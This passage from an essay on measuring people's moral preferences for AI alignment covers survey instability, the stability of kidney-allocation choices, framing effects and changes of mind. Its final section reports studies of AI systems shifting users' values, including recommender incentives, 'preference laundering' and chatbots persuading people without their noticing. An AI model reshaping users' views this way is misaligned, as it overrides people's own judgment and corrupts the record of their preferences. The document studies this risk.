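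By contrast, a member of the charity's staff chose the model learned from her pairwise comparisons over the one built from her rules. She thought about daily operations when comparing pairs and gave a lot of weight to travel time, but she gave more weight to poverty and income when writing rules. She found the rules appealing as an ideal, but considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. Her choice could affect where donations went, because the models voted on each one. Participants had on average given the three staff members 46% of the votes, so about 15% depended on which model she picked.

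*WeBuildAI* acknowledges that the method seemed to influence what people focused on and sometimes what rules they made. Letting them choose between the results doesn't remove that influence, but it lets them reject a result they don't recognise as their own. This is a good answer to Baum's question about who should choose, at least when the aim is fairness. A self-driving car could similarly show the environmentalist the speeds implied by her driving and by her questionnaire answers, and ask her which she wants it to use.

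The designer keeps some control, since someone has to build and explain the two models. Lee and colleagues chose the factors, and left out each organisation's type and address because these might have prompted biased assumptions about the people it served. For many participants, the learned model was also the more recent one, which may be why they preferred it. The process took four or five sessions over a year, which few members of the public would accept.

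The Moral Machine's sliders were a quicker version of the same idea. They showed visitors an estimate of their own preferences and let them correct it, and more than half a million people did so. Their answers about status show why asking was useful, because a weight that a person rejects as soon as she sees it is unlikely to reflect her ethical view, even if it predicts her choices well.

But her correction may not last. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which preferences an AI should follow when people's moral preferences change over time. Lee and colleagues had participants choose between their two models only once, so nobody knows whether the same people would have made the same choice a month later.

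## Whether people have settled views to measure

If a volunteer at the food charity preferred a different model a month later, she might have changed her mind, been careless on one of the two occasions, or never had a view about distributing food until a researcher asked for one. Most of the methods described so far assume that a person has a view and that the difficulty is finding it. If she has no settled view, there is no existing opinion against which to judge the accuracy of her answers.

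### Noisy answers or invented ones

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse examined Americans' answers to the same policy questions, asked several times over four years. Many people had switched sides. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, though real changes of mind should have accumulated and made the four-year match worse. Converse found that such data could fit an extreme model in which some people never change their minds and everyone else answers at random. He called the random answers "nonattitudes".

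Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to vague questions and answer categories. When he allowed for the error these introduce, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. On his account, people have definite views, but surveys measure them imprecisely.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people have conflicting views on most issues and answer survey questions from whatever comes to mind. A woman asked whether a chatbot should report crimes might say yes on Monday because she thinks of a stalker, and no on Thursday because she thinks of a teenage shoplifter. She holds both concerns but has never weighed them against each other.

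Psychologists reached a similar conclusion from experiments on gambling. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. People do this systematically, so neither answer is a slip. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering, so a question helps create the preference it is supposed to measure.

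"Constructed" can mean several things, however. *Values and preferences* points out that if it means only that preferences vary with context, all preferences are constructed, because context affects nearly every part of a judgment. People whose preferences vary in this way can still have firm principles. For example, a doctor who always respects patients' wishes will treat two patients differently if they want different things.

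The dispute is still open. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* examines whether survey answers are unstable because people have no preferences or because researchers use bad surveys. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, neither explanation held up when the researchers tested it. The share of answers that change when people are asked again is about the same as in a 1948 study of voters.

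### The same patients, ten times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's ethical choices stay the same over time. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose one patient from each pair. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

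The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people. On three pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed, participants gave their own most frequent answer at least 99% of the time. On three pairs that divided people, they did so 85.8% to 87.9% of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second only 10, but the second had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. Only five people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

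Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people sometimes departed from their usual answers. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, and when asked to confirm a choice in a pop-up window, they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the two patients didn't explain much either. The best predictor of unusual answers was how close the patients' scores were under the participant's own estimated weights. Someone with settled weights and a little random error would behave like this, because a small error can reverse only a close decision.

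Close decisions also reveal the most about a person's weights, as the earlier example of valuing a dependent in years of life showed, so researchers can't leave them out.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% or so for models of two different people. Some of the mismatch between models of the same person comes from the modeling itself, since models of a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule matched only 89% of the time. But the gap between 80% and 89% suggests that real participants changed how they decided.

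### What asking again can fix

Suppose a woman has a settled view about a hard case and gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and that each slip is independent of the others. If a researcher asks her three times and takes the majority, the chance of getting her usual answer is the chance that she gives it all three times plus the chance that she gives it exactly twice:

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.95

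With five answers, it rises to 98%. Under the same model, an apparently steady person can look fickle. If asked twice, she has a 24% chance (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) of giving two different answers, close to the 23% in the headline about surveys.

But 86% is an average, and some people were steadier than others. On each controversial pair in the larger study, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while eight or nine gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time. The least steady people may have been close to guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would score about 59% on average, because whichever patient came up more often would count as the usual choice. If half of a group always gives its usual answer and the other half gives it 72% of the time, the average is still 86%, but the majority of three answers matches a person's usual answer only 90% of the time,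 and all the errors come from the less steady half.

The errors in a participant's repeated answers also need to be independent. If a researcher asks the same question three times on the afternoon after a participant's father has been refused a transplant, the answers will be consistent, but they will reflect how the participant felt that afternoon and may not show a settled view.

Some people may not have a usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients could choose differently from day to day and still follow a consistent policy. Treating her majority answer as her view would attribute to her a preference she doesn't have, much as a forced choice does when a person would rather flip a coin.

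Giving a model data on how stable each person's preferences are doesn't improve its accuracy much. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, using kidney data from the same project. In the larger dataset, one algorithm's accuracy rose from 90.88% to 90.92%, and another's fell from 86.98% to 86.32%.

### The same mistake every time

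Asking a question repeatedly can't remove an error that affects every answer. In a 1981 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. In the group that read this version, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers told another group that 400 people would die under the certain option, which is the same outcome, only 22% chose it. Someone who read the "saved" version ten times could give the same answer each time because of that word.

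*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments on how wording affects moral judgments, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed different people different wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. If people would otherwise divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, an effect of 0.22 means roughly 54% would say yes under one wording and 46% under the other. That could decide a close vote, but most people would give the same answer either way.

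Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from order effects. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 philosophers and 921 other academics under conditions meant to help the philosophers do better. They used well-known cases and made half the participants wait before answering, with instructions to think about other ways of describing the case.

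The order and wording of moral problems can change people's answers, even when those people are philosophers. Among participants who first read about pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar to save five people, 45% rated this and diverting the boxcar with a switch as equally good or bad. Among those who read about the switch first, 24% did. In a version of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% chose it when they were described as lives saved. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems were no less affected by the order of the cases.

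One of the original findings didn't replicate, though. In 2012, the order of the cases seemed to change how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The difference was 16 percentage points in 2012 but three in the follow-up, a gap that could easily be chance. The evidence that order influences judgments about cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it influences which principles people endorse.

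Other effects have disappeared. In 2021, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* tested five supposed biases on moral philosophers and laypeople. Earlier research had suggested that people judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it, but the study found no such effect in either group. The disease problem produced the largest effect, and the only one that was clearly significant among the philosophers.

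In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) suggests that framing effects reveal intuitions that are perfectly stable but contradict each other. Psychologists used to think that a dirty desk or a picture of money could transform someone's moral judgments. Together with framing effects, this seemed to show that people's views are very unstable. But the experiments on desks and money failed to replicate, while framing effects held up. Knobe feels drawn to the certain option in one version of the disease problem and the gamble in the other, yet he also thinks that the right answer can't depend on the wording. The conflict remains after he has noticed it, as a visual illusion does.

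If Knobe is right, a person can have a settled reaction to each description of a policy without having a settled view of the policy. A researcher could check by asking about both descriptions. If the answers agree, she can be more confident in them, and if they don't, she can show the person the conflict. Asking about both may also weaken the effect of wording. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, people's choices were closer to an even split when they had just answered a similar question with the opposite wording.

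### When someone changes her mind

Suppose a woman chooses patient A in seven sessions and patient B in the next three, because she has come to think that a patient's drinking shouldn't count. Her stability is 70%, the same as that of someone who always favours A but chooses B by mistake three times in ten. Taking the majority answer works for the person who made mistakes, but for the woman it records a view she has given up. Asking her more often before she changed her mind would have made that wrong answer look even more certain.

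The order of a person's answers helps to distinguish random slips from a change of mind. If three slips fell at random among ten answers, they would all come at the end only once in 120 times. With only two answers, a switch could be either. Even three rounds of interviews may not be enough. *Measuring Issue Preferences* attributes the long stalemate between Converse's theory and its rival partly to researchers' reliance on three-round data. Hill (2001), in *An Extension and Test of Converse’s “Black-and-White” Model of Response Stability*, added to the model a group of people who change their opinions for good reasons, so that researchers could estimate how common they are. They may be rare in politics, since Zaller and Feldman note that longer series of interviews suggest nearly all the instability is random.

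*Moral Change or Noise?* examined whether people changed their minds about which of two patients should get a kidney. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These 404 were probably more conscientious than the rest, so other people's answers may be less stable. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and they did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

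The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well the models agreed. They then divided people into four groups, according to whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median:

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on fewer facts about the patients |
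| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They relied on fewer facts, having started with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They continued to use many facts |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many facts and kept changing how much each one mattered |

People's answers showed signs of real change as well as noise. Models of the same person agreed less the longer the gap between sessions. Converse looked for this pattern and didn't find it, though here it was weak, with a correlation of −0.12. For the 153 people in the least stable group, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as the person answered more questions.

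The people whose answers were least stable were also the hardest to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's own answers, its error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was only five points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors for all four groups. An AI that acts on individual views would therefore do worst for people who find the choices difficult, which is a problem if the reason for consulting them was fairness.

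### Tired or wiser?

In both groups with stable answers, people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Suppose a participant begins by considering eight facts about each patient and ends by considering only years of life gained and dependents. She may be tired of reading the whole list, or she may have concluded, after judging 200 pairs, that the other six facts shouldn't decide who lives. She would choose the same patients in either case, so her choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

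Tracking what she looks at also wouldn't show whether she is tired or has decided that drinking is irrelevant, because in both cases she would stop checking how much each patient drinks. Giving her a rest would be more useful. If researchers randomly assigned some people to sessions of ten pairs and others to sessions of 60, fatigue should narrow people's attention mainly in the long sessions. They could also point out a fact the participant had ignored, such as a patient's high chance of rejecting the kidney, and ask whether she wants to change her answer, since someone who was just tired will often say yes.

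*Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. It asked participants to describe their strategies, but only at the end of the fifth session. Asking at the beginning too would have shown whether a participant who stopped using a fact had also stopped thinking it should matter. In the kidney interviews described earlier, a few people explained such a change as it happened.

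People can give fluent reasons for answers that aren't theirs, so their reasons are worth testing on new cases. If a participant says she now ignores a patient's drinking because nobody chooses to be an addict, she should also ignore a history of drug addiction. If she was tired and made up the reason afterwards, she would be less likely to apply it to a new case.

### The earlier view, the later one or neither

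If a participant's answers changed because she was tired, the designer should probably follow the earlier ones, and if they changed because she learned something, the later ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* recommends roughly this. For people whose answers remain unsettled, it suggests either continuing to ask them until they form a view or acting on their present answers while showing them the inconsistencies.

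Some methods favour a person's earlier or later preferences without anyone noticing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who found that systems that learn from demonstrations favour people's earlier preferences, while training on people's ratings favours the preferences they have after an interaction. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. This avoids choosing between earlier and later preferences, but it would often stop the AI from doing anything.

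If the aim is fairness, a person's later view seems the better default, since it is the one she would defend now. The case for it is strong when she remembers her old reasons and can say what is wrong with them. If she can't explain the change and might reverse it next week, the case is weak, and a designer who has time to wait should ask her again.

Some people are undecided, and it is accurate to record them that way. An AI that allocates kidneys still has to choose a patient, and Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients won't be indifferent even if the person choosing is. But a designer who records indecision can use a lottery or a public rule in close cases, instead of letting the choice depend on someone's mood on a given day.

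### When the AI changes the view

Following the later view is riskier if the AI helped to produce it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how a recommender system can gain an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a similar process "preference laundering", because the system's objectives end up recorded as the user's wishes. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a milder loop in language models, in which training a model towards whatever people approve of makes other qualities rarer in the responses people judge next.

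Two experiments suggest that conversations with AI can shift people's ethical views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version based its arguments on moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other on the best overall consequences. A week before the discussions, the two groups had similar views. Afterwards, each group had moved towards the principles its AI argued from, and the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on a measure of commitment to rules and 0.98 on a measure of concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

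Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the arguments. That may be so, but the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, and some participants may just have remembered their earlier answers. New dilemmas would have been a better test. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 274 Americans about policies that the AI hadn't discussed, including euthanasia and compulsory vaccination. People who had talked to the rule-based version became more committed to rules, and people more committed to rules tended to support most of the policies less. The consequence-based version had no such indirect effect.

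Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and raise those below it. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

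Noise could produce some of this pattern without any persuasion. A very high rating is more likely than a moderate one to be too high by chance, so it will tend to fall the next time. The chatbot always argued in the direction that ratings would tend to move anyway. The neutral conversations covered acts with both high and low ratings, so these movements could cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out noise as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because people found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers could have asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

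In both experiments, the researchers instructed the AIs to take a side, so an ordinary assistant may have less effect. But an assistant that acts on someone's ethics will talk to her far more often than these chatbots did. If it updates its record of her views from those conversations, it could gradually replace her views with its own, and the record would show her agreeing with it more every year.

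Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will inevitably influence people and propose limits on how much. They would also require that the person endorse the influence in retrospect. A sufficiently persuasive AI could pass that test by changing what the person endorses, so the limits matter more than the endorsement.

A designer could measure an assistant's influence on users' ethical views by randomly giving users different versions of it and asking them all the same ethical questions a year later. If the groups' answers differed, the assistants must have caused the difference. That wouldn't prove manipulation, because one version might have given better arguments. To check, the designer could show each group the arguments the other had heard. If their answers then became more alike, the groups had probably disagreed only because they had heard different arguments. If their answers still differed,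 the designer couldn't tell from them which group's views to use.
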